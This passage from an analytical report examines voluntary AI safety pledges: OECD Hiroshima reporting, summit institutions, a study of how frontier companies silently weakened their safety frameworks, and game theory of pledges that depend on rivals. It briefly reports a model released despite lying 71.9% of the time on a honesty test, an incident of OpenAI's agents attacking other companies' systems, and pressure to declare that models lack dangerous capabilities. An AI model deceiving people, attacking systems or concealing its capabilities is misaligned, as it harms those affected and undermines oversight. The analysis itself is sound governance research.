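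The government may have pressed companies harder in private. Under the Seoul text, companies should share sensitive details with their home governments even when they withhold them from the public. But private talks do not embarrass a company in front of its customers or rivals, and that embarrassment is the main pressure a voluntary review can apply. It was a small nonprofit, rather than the government, that publicly named companies.

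### How the Hiroshima reports work

The G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries that studies economic policy, to monitor its 2023 code of conduct. After a trial in summer 2024, the OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire three days before the Paris summit. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the questionnaire's first round.

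The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, which covered finding risks, managing them, publishing information about models, internal governance, labelling AI-generated content, safety research and wider social benefits. Organisations answered in their own words, at any length. The OECD published the answers in full and encouraged organisations to update them each year.

The G7 reporting system is closer to the reporting half of pledge-and-review than anything in the Seoul text. However, the OECD does not check the answers before publishing them or certify that an organisation follows the code, and other companies and governments do not formally question the organisation. Only organisations in the OECD's member countries and some associated countries can file, which excludes the Chinese developers.

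### Who filed, and who came back

Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026 by the end of November. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all filed in the first round, as did many large Japanese firms. Amazon followed in October 2025. Meta and xAI did not file in either year.

The growth came mainly from organisations that do not build frontier models. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 filed again in 2026, and 19 others filed for the first time. The newcomers included the model developer Cohere, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and several small consultancies. A Korean preparatory school has filed twice. Such reports may be useful to the organisations that file them, but they do not make up for the lack of a report from Meta.

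When the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire in May 2026, more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, according to OECD (2026). The deadline for inclusion in the next official analysis was 1 September. By the end of November, fewer than half of these organisations had a report on the OECD's site. Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank were among those without one. Some reports may be awaiting publication, and the OECD accepts new ones all year.

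Similarly, Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the first version of the system went on to submit a report.

### Comparing one year with the next

A review can make pledges stricter only if someone can tell whether a company has improved. This was difficult even within one year in the first round of G7 reports. Bogen and colleagues examined 24 reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details about particular models, and one focused mainly on models. Most did not clearly separate what the organisation already did from what it planned to do. Many described red-teaming programmes but gave few figures, such as error rates, to show how well the tests worked.

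The answers lacked detail partly because of how the questions were worded. Many were about whether an organisation did something, so a company could answer yes and add little. The largest developers had the most staff to write detailed answers, but they often linked to their own policy documents instead. A company can change a linked page, so a reader a year later may not find the version originally cited.

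The second version makes reports even harder to compare across years. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, it keeps the same seven sections but changes some of the questions and combines multiple choice with written answers. If a company wrote three paragraphs about outside testing in 2025 and ticked a box for it in 2026, readers couldn't tell from the two reports whether the amount of testing had changed.

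The change may still prove useful later. Multiple-choice answers are easier to count, and if the OECD keeps the new questions for several years, outsiders could track each company's answers from 2026 onwards. The new version also asks developers and users of AI different questions, as Bogen and colleagues had recommended. They had also wanted organisations to state which parts of a report an outsider had audited and to explain how their practices had changed over time. Those two steps would do the most to turn the reports into a review.

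Analysts disagree about how much the first round achieved. The OECD (2025) concluded that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks. It relied on self-reports from 20 organisations and had no earlier reports to compare them with, so its evidence cannot show that reporting caused any improvement.

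Organisations told researchers that filing reports helped them internally, for example by making them decide who was responsible for what. That benefit is plausible, particularly for firms with immature procedures, and it resembles Responsible Care's apparent success in reducing accidents.

Companies may also resist changes that would make their reports comparable. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the filers and proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but met with objections. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with strong practices gains little reputation from a report that looks like everyone else's, while a company with weak practices has reason to keep the reports looking alike.

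### What the summits built

Defenders of the summits can reply that the meetings matter because they create institutions that keep working after the leaders leave, so it is wrong to judge the summits by what leaders ask of companies in the declarations.

The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which had reached its second edition by February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts and nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of that summit. At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link AI safety institutes in a network. These institutes employ people who can test models themselves, so governments depend less on what companies tell them.

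The institutes also continued after the agenda changed at the Paris summit. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, which many people saw as a retreat from safety. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons said the institute had since built an international coalition with Canada, Amazon, Anthropic and others to research safeguards. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name but continued to test models.

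Government testing institutes could eventually strengthen pledges in two ways. Better tests allow companies to write more precise thresholds, as Abbott and Snidal's account of soft law would predict, and skilled government testers could check whether a company had respected its own thresholds. So far the public has seen more of the first than the second. An institute that depends on companies for early access to their models may hesitate to criticise them, since that access is voluntary and companies can withdraw it.

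The defence therefore justifies holding summits, but it does not show that they have worked as a review. The network and the scientific report make a review more feasible, but governments have not yet conducted one.

### The Manchester Compact

The British government now proposes to use its institute's expertise in a new agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

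- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third would add the outside checking that the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima reports lack. It could strengthen existing pledges without changing their thresholds. Its effect depends largely on details the government has not settled, such as who chooses the experts, what they may see and whether they can publish. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

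In the announcement, Burnham did not mention the Seoul commitments, propose to examine how companies had kept them, or set a date for a second round. The government could easily add both a review and a second round, for instance by asking all twenty Seoul signatories to report in 2027 on what they have published and changed since Seoul. Switzerland, which plans to host the next AI summit in Geneva that year, could do the same.

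Getting agreement will be harder. The G20 works by consensus, so its least willing member can limit the terms. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China on board. In September 2026, under the American presidency, the G20 issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with AI's promise for productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. Britain is prioritising an international agreement over an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

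Burnham has an argument that the hosts of the Paris and New Delhi summits emphasized less. The AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If other governments accept that warning, they may ask for more than another round of self-written reports.

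## How companies have revised their safety frameworks

*Silent Revision*, a paper published in September 2026 by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, compares successive versions of companies' safety frameworks commitment by commitment. Governments did not examine these changes at the summits. Zhu found that when companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened it about three times out of four. But they also added many new commitments, and if those count as changes, slightly under half of all changes were weakenings.

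### Tracing a commitment

Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, including nine files that a company had replaced without changing the version label. Only seven of the developers had issued a new labelled version. Those seven had made 19 revisions in total, and Zhu traced 12: four by xAI, two each by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each by Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. Anthropic had published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, for five of the seven revisions that Zhu did not trace.

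Zhu counted any statement in which a company undertakes to do something as a commitment, whether the wording was "must" or only "may". Zhu treated a passage in the next version as the same commitment if it covered the same subject, even if the company had reworded or moved it. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what must happen in response to a test result.

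Zhu then recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Zhu counted commitments with no earlier counterpart as added. For each material change, Zhu also checked what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a blog post or list of changes.

Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. Its February 2026 version weakened this to at least every twelve months. The changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not the direction of the change. Zhu coded this as partially announced. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The next version of its framework has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the changelog's twelve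 items mentions the difference, so that change is silent.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's account fails to identify. It has two forms:

Strict rate = (S + H) / M

Lenient rate = S / M

Companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes (M), of which companies fully announced 140, partially announced 134 (H) and did not announce 118 (S). The strict rate, (S + H)/M, counts partially announced changes as silent and is 252 out of 392, or 64 percent. The lenient rate, S/M, leaves them out and is 118 out of 392, or 30 percent.

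These rates exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. If a changelog describes a whole section in one line, splitting a commitment in that section into three can turn one unidentified change into three. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

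### Three-quarters of what?

Across the 12 revisions, companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 commitments, strengthened 77 and added 173. The share that got weaker depends on which commitments are included in the total.

| Compared with | Total | Weakened, removed or relocated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All existing commitments, changed or not | 536 | 230 | 43% |
| Material changes to existing commitments | 306 | 230 | 75% |
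| All material changes, including additions | 480 | 230 | 48% |
| All material changes, leaving out Meta | 399 | 219 | 55% |

(The paper's text gives 306 changes to existing commitments, while the rows of its main table add up to 307.)

The 75 percent figure covers only existing commitments that companies changed. It excludes commitments they left alone and ones they added, so it is a poor summary of the frameworks as a whole. Zhu also coded a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without those 54 mixed cases, the figure falls to 70 percent.

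The companies differ a great deal.

| Company | Revisions traced | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Weakened share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 71% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 | 49% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 46% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 43% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 39% |
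| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 14% |

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies with more weakenings than strengthenings and additions combined. They were also the first to publish frameworks, so they may have made promises in 2023 that later companies never made. The count of Naver's additions is probably too high, because only a summary page of its 2024 framework is still public, and some of the commitments that look new may have been in the full text.

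No version of the count shows how much each commitment matters. Suppose a company drops its promise to withhold a dangerous model and adds ten promises about the format of its reports. It would score one weakening and ten additions, although most people would consider the framework much weaker. A company that removes ten obsolete procedures and adds one strict limit could likewise score as weaker even though its framework became stricter.

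Zhu treated present-tense descriptions of a company's practices as commitments of the firmest kind. That is reasonable for a policy document, but it means a company can add commitments without changing what it does, just by describing its existing routines in more detail.

### How reliable the coding is

Zhu used language models for much of the coding. A model from Anthropic's Claude family helped with the first pass through 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of them one by one. Zhu had the model repeat the exercise three times and re-examined the 249 commitments on which any run had disagreed. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. No other person coded the texts independently. Zhu wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis to test, and settled the disagreements. The Claude models may agree partly because they share tendencies, and Anthropic, which makes them, is one of the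 companies in the study.

The two other models' codes closely matched Zhu's final codes on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored only about 0.6 on whether a company had announced a change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was fully or partially announced.

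The re-examination lowered the share of weakenings only from 77 to 75 percent, but it cut the lenient silent rate from 53 to 30 percent. The evidence that companies loosened old terms is therefore stronger than the evidence about how openly they did it.

This matters most for Zhu's finding that companies are more often silent about weakening a commitment than about adding or strengthening one. By the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 62 percent of additions and 52 percent of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the gap between weakenings and strengthenings nearly disappears, at 33 and 30 percent. Companies mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were vaguer about how they had changed it. The finding therefore depends on the distinction the coders found hardest to make. It is also based on only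 54 strengthenings, and four of the eight revisions had four or fewer strengthenings each.

Zhu considers two explanations for why changelogs omit some changes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, showed how specialists can each miss what their organisation is doing as a whole. People who write a changelog may likewise describe the changes they set out to make and overlook others, which would explain omissions in general. Other sociologists have argued that organisations advertise the formal procedures they adopt and say less about what they do in practice, which would lead changelogs to omit weakenings more often. Zhu thinks the results fit the second explanation better, but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. Because the difference in omission rates between weakenings and other changes is fragile, simple oversight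 could account for most of what Zhu found.

### Changelogs and redlines

A company can publish a long account of a revision without fully identifying most of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its framework, issued in February 2026, ran to about 14,000 words and fully identified 28 of the 86 material changes. In it, the company explained at length why it had removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of its April 2026 revision fully identified 14 of 27 changes.

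Lists had a slightly lower strict silent rate than prose (61 versus 70 percent), but with only eight revisions the difference could easily be due to chance. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave less out.

Redlines show every change between versions, and Anthropic has published them for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu traced the revision from 3.0 to 3.1 as a test. Of 61 commitments, Anthropic kept 56, weakened four and added one. The redline marked all five changes, but the written accounts that came with it missed one and described another without indicating whether it made the framework stricter or weaker.

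But a redline also marks trivial edits, and it does not show which changes matter or whether they make the policy stricter. In this case, six of the 15 marked passages were editorial, such as the new version number and date. Zhu suggests that companies list every material change and whether it makes the policy stricter or looser, so that readers can check the list against the text.

Checking how a framework changed requires the old text. The changelog for Anthropic's separate compliance framework describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so nobody outside can confirm what changed. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file of its first framework without changing the version number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, while the replacement covered only those that exceeded them. Meta's later changelog lists the original framework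 and the second version, but not this edit. Zhu found it because the Internet Archive had kept a copy.

### Meta's additions and DeepMind's missing number

Meta's 2026 revision looks better in the count than any other, with 57 additions and more strengthenings than weakenings. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control over AI systems to the risks it covers. Meta promises to publish a report on the risks of each major release and a description of how its models should behave. The company also names the officials responsible for decisions and promises to protect employees who report violations.

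Meta also changed when its rules apply. The old framework's main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and the new framework's test is whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. A model can contribute substantially without being essential, so more models should meet the new test.

Meta made its response to dangerous models less definite. It changed its rule from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at the "high" risk level, and from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the "critical" level. Meta stated this plainly in the changelog, so Zhu coded the change at the high level as announced. In its public announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new framework "more rigorous" and did not mention the looser responses.

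Suppose a company's old test would flag two of its next ten models, and the company would withhold both. Its new test would flag five, but the company could release each one after adding safeguards it judges good enough. More models would get scrutiny, though the company might withhold none. Whether the public is safer depends on how well the safeguards work, which the number of flagged models doesn't measure.

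The old rule also arguably allowed Meta to release a model after fixing it, since according to the text that Zhu quotes, it told staff to reduce the risk to moderate levels as well as not to release the model. The new framework explicitly allows this and gives some figures. In one test of whether a model refuses to help with biological weapons, Meta's example of an acceptable result is a safe response at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers use standard tricks to get around the safeguards. Outsiders can check such figures far more easily than a promise of adequate safeguards, but the figures are not necessarily strict, since a model could give unsafe answers to up to 60 percent of the requests that use these tricks and still pass.

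In 2025, Google DeepMind removed a number from its threshold for models that speed up AI research. Under version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from February, a model would cross the threshold if AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Version 3.0, from September, has only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also narrowed the threshold from models that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development to models that have been used that way, so a model could have the ability and not count until somebody had used it.

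The old threshold was not exact either, since the "2x" was only an example, but it had a fixed baseline. Suppose AI progress ran at 1 unit a year from 2020 to 2024, 1.5 units in 2025 and 2 units in 2026. By the old standard, the rate of progress would have doubled by 2026. A company that used the 2025 rate as its historical baseline would see a rise of only a third, and could reasonably say that the threshold was still some way off.

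In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) did not mention the missing figure. They wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. They also described real extensions, including a new threshold for models that manipulate people and safety reviews before large internal uses of models that could accelerate AI research.

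The next revision, in April 2026, was stricter on balance, with 10 changes that strengthened the framework, 11 additions and 6 changes that weakened it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) tracks some risks at an earlier stage and calls for better protection of model weights against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but it does not restore the number.

Choosing a number may be hard, but Meta has at least attempted a measurable test. It uses the same phrase about progress accelerating from historical rates and explains it in a footnote. Progress counts as accelerating if models master new benchmarks in several fields within six months of their release, and do so for at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field within 18 months. This may be a poor measure of research speed, but outsiders could apply it.

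### Learning or dilution

Companies say they revise their frameworks because they have learned from using them. Flynn and colleagues credited "lessons learned from implementing previous versions", and Google DeepMind (2025) had already said version 2.0 resulted from applying the first framework to models such as Gemini 2.0. Anthropic said version 3.0 aimed for "more realistic" commitments that were still difficult.

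The explanation is plausible, because the people who wrote the first frameworks were guessing. An earlier version of Anthropic's framework required a full assessment whenever a model's effective compute, a measure of training that accounts for better algorithms, had grown fourfold, or after six months' worth of improvements in drawing out a model's abilities. Version 3.0 replaced this with risk reports every three to six months. Zhu coded the change as a weakening, but it could be an improvement, because effective compute is hard to estimate and may be a poor measure of danger, while anyone can check whether a report is late. However, a schedule based on the calendar does not adjust when AI progress speeds up.

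Stelling and colleagues note that a framework can serve as a company's working document or as a promise to outsiders. Frequent changes suit a working document, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient.

A company can also learn from experience and weaken its pledge at the same time. It may drop a promise because keeping it is more expensive than expected, but that doesn't show the promise was unnecessary. To defend the looser pledge as an improvement, the company needs evidence about risk.

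| What to look at | Points to learning | Points to dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | Results showing that the old term raised false alarms or missed real dangers | Cost, delay or what rivals are doing |
| Replacement | A new term that catches the same danger | Nothing, or more discretion |
| Timing | Before the company knows how its next model will perform | Just before it releases a model that would fail the old term |
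| Conduct | Testing stays as thorough or improves | Testing becomes shorter or narrower |

Companies loosened three terms for every one they tightened, which is some further reason to suspect that they diluted their frameworks, but not proof. If the early terms were honest guesses, some would have been too strict and others too lenient, so companies should have tightened about as many as they loosened. But companies may have been deliberately cautious at first. They also usually fill a gap in a framework by adding a new commitment, so some corrections of lenient terms are probably counted among the 173 additions.

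A better test would be to apply the old and new rules to the same model. Suppose a company used to withhold any model that scored above 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge, but has since raised the limit to 70 and released a model that scores 60. If a controlled trial finds that people with the model get no further towards making a weapon than people with a search engine, the old limit was probably too strict. Without such a trial, the company has released a model that it would previously have withheld, with no new evidence that the model is safe. Companies already have both sets of rules and the test results, so they could publish this comparison with every revision.

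## Competition and pledges that depend on rivals

Companies sometimes loosen a safety framework because of what their rivals are doing or might do. Anthropic gave that reason in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause development. Competition may also explain other weakenings. In *Silent Revision*, weakenings made up three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments, but Zhu did not test for causes.

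A conditional pledge ties the strength of a company's promise to what its rivals do. Such a pledge can also tighten, because the company may have to become stricter when its rivals do. Whether this works depends largely on how much a company gains by cutting corners while its rivals are careful.

### When it pays to be strict

Suppose companies A and B have each finished a powerful new model. Each can be strict and hold its model back until the safeguards are ready, or be lax and release it at once. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

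| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A is lax | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best when both are strict. But a company that is strict alone loses its customers to the other and gets nothing. If A expects B to be strict with probability p, its average payoffs are

Strict: 4p

Lax: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Being strict is the better choice only if 4p > p + 2, so p must be above two-thirds. If A puts the chance at 60 percent, it expects 2.4 from being strict and 2.6 from being lax, and it releases the model. Two companies that would both rather be strict can therefore end up lax because neither trusts the other enough. A believable promise would solve this problem, since neither company gains by breaking it while the other keeps it.

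If the payoff for being lax alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to release wins most of the market, the average payoff from being lax becomes 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2. This is more than 4p whatever A expects B to do. Even if A is certain that B will be strict, it gains one unit by being lax. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to match a rival's strictness has little effect without enforcement. A penalty of 2 units for being lax alone would restore the payoffs of the first game. If inspectors caught only half the breaches, the penalty would have to be 4 to have the same average effect.

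Companies release models repeatedly, so they can also punish each other. Suppose B will be strict until A is lax, and lax from then on. If A values each release at a fraction d of the one before, staying strict pays when

4/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + 2d/(1 − d)

which holds if d is at least one-third. If B needs two releases to notice that A has cheated, d must be at least 0.58, because A collects the higher payoff for longer. The threat fails altogether if a single release could put A permanently ahead.

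The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will be strict. Suppose being strict benefits a company only if every rival is strict too, and the company still needs to be two-thirds sure that they all will be. If it has four rivals who decide independently, it must think each one is about 90 percent likely to be strict.

People who write about AI tend to assume the harsher game, as the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests. The record does not show whether they are right. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes the 2023 open letter that asked all developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Developers could have refused to pause in either game, since a company that expects its rivals to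 carry on does better by carrying on too.

Companies might also change the payoffs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "race to the top" in which careful companies attract better staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If a good reputation raised the payoff for being strict alone from 0 to 1, the threshold in the first game would fall from two-thirds to a half, but being lax would still always give the higher payoff in the second.

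Amodei concedes that a company can best raise other companies' standards when it is in the lead, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off if the standard at the "top" is inadequate. He also worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

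Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger and listed the safeguards each level needed. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

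Anthropic's promise to pause always allowed exceptions. In 2023 it allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. A pause remained the default, and rivals' behaviour was a reason for an exception.

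Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reversed this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

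Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for the most capable models. One threshold covers a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into a single year. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that not even a powerful state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, thorough logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports, but it does not promise to meet the standard it recommends.

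If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because competitors' models pose similar risks, it requires itself to publish its comparison with those competitors and describe its efforts to get governments to act. When that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors, must approve the risk report. These requirements make the decision more visible but still allow it.

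Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, quoted in Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a capability could force a ruinous delay. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Still, his point counts against strict pledges in general, since a company that tests its own models can avoid acting on a strict pledge by deciding that its condition has not been met.

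Companies can also decide that a rule does not apply. In August 2025 xAI barred itself from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, arguing that the limit did not cover a model designed for coding.

In her reply to Anthropic, Gallagher accepts much of the company's diagnosis. She writes that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, and concludes that someone other than the companies should write the standards. She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. The two argued that investors and suppliers of computing power, who pay for training runs that cost billions, will not tolerate promises that reduce the returns.

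Another objection is that every developer can use Anthropic's argument. Felstead observes that each may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If they all reason this way, the least careful company sets the pace, even though each of the others has a respectable reason for following it. The new policy is also in tension with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to hold back any model it could not make safe enough, because the Seoul text makes no exception for what rivals do.

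The change may have reduced the policy's depth less than it seems. Anthropic never had to pause under the old policy, so nobody knows whether it would have kept its promise to do so. If Hermle and Leicht are right, the company would have abandoned the promise as soon as keeping it became burdensome, and the pledge was shallow from the start. But Anthropic counts forcing work on safeguards among the old policy's successes, which suggests that the threat of a pause changed what its staff did.

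### Clauses that let safeguards fall

Ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge that it is making the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

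The clause has a sensible basis, because refusing to help with a weapon protects fewer people if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. But a second unguarded model may still add danger by being better at some steps or reaching more users. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the added risk was meaningful.

The last condition sets a minimum, but a low one. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on some scale and a careless rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 4 and still be more protective. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all do the same, so one careless company could weaken safeguards across the industry. The clause would not require OpenAI to improve if a rival's safeguards rated 9.

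Google DeepMind included a similar condition in the February 2025 version of its framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless all relevant developers adopted them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This condition is vaguer than OpenAI's clause, and Google DeepMind did not state a trigger or promise to remain more careful than the least careful company.

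Meta's first framework had no such explicit clause, but its "uniquely enable" test could have a similar effect. Once a rival had released a model that could give the same help, Meta could argue that its own model enabled nothing unique. In 2026, Meta replaced the test with one that depends much less on what other companies have released.

### Promises that rise together

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with three commitments that depend on competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections and delay until it can. If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic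 could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay a release.

These commitments can make Anthropic more careful, but only in narrow circumstances. The second requires evidence about all the relevant competitors, so it doesn't apply if even one of them is careless or secretive. And if OpenAI adopted the same text while both companies were lax, neither would have evidence that the other was careful, so both could stay lax without breaking their commitments.

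*Price carbon — I will if you will* (Cramton, MacKay, Ockenfels and Stoft, 2015) proposed a way around this kind of deadlock in climate policy. Published shortly before the Paris conference, it argued that separate national pledges encourage free riding, and that countries should instead negotiate one commitment that would bind each of them only if the others accepted it too.

A simple game shows why pledges that depend on rivals could help. Ten players have $10 each and can put any amount into a pot. An organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally. A player who puts in a dollar gets back only 20 cents of it, so a selfish player gives nothing, and everyone ends with $10. Now let each player name an amount, and have the organiser collect the lowest amount named from everybody. A player who names $10 never pays more than the others, while naming less may reduce what everyone puts in, which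 loses that player $2 for each dollar saved. Selfish players now have good reason to name $10, and if they all do, they finish with $20 each.

For climate policy, Cramton and colleagues favoured a common minimum price on carbon emissions. Governments can compare prices more easily than targets measured from different base years. Each government could set this price through a tax or a permit market and keep the revenue.

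Unlike the players in the game, countries and companies differ from one another. If the least willing party wants very little, the lowest offer will be very low, as in the earlier case of five developers who all had to consent to one rule. Cramton and colleagues proposed paying poorer countries to get them to accept a higher price. AI companies could similarly share tests and safeguards with smaller rivals, so that a stricter rule would cost those rivals less. Somebody must also do the organiser's job of collecting what the players named, which in the climate proposal might mean trade penalties for countries that did not comply.

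Looser conditional pledges have a discouraging record. Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the European Union promised to cut emissions by 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2020, or by 30 percent if other countries made comparable efforts, but it never adopted the higher target. Australia promised a cut of 5 percent from 2000 levels, or up to 25 percent if others did enough. The government's advisory body, the Climate Change Authority, concluded in 2014 that the conditions for going beyond 5 percent had been met, but the government kept the lower target. If the party making such a pledge also judges whether others have done enough, it can always decide that they have not.

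### Pacing the frontier

In mid-2026 Anthropic moved from matching rivals' safeguards towards slowing down alongside those rivals. Felstead discusses an essay in which Anthropic's research institute wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The word "expect" makes this a forecast rather than a promise. Fortune (2026) reports that employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing frontier AI development.

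*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into a plan that September. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems showed what a more capable swarm might do. He wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, whereas slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

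His first step was to let outside evaluators work inside each company, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third was for governments to seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. The second step depends on the first, since no company can trust a shared limit unless someone can see whether the others are obeying it.

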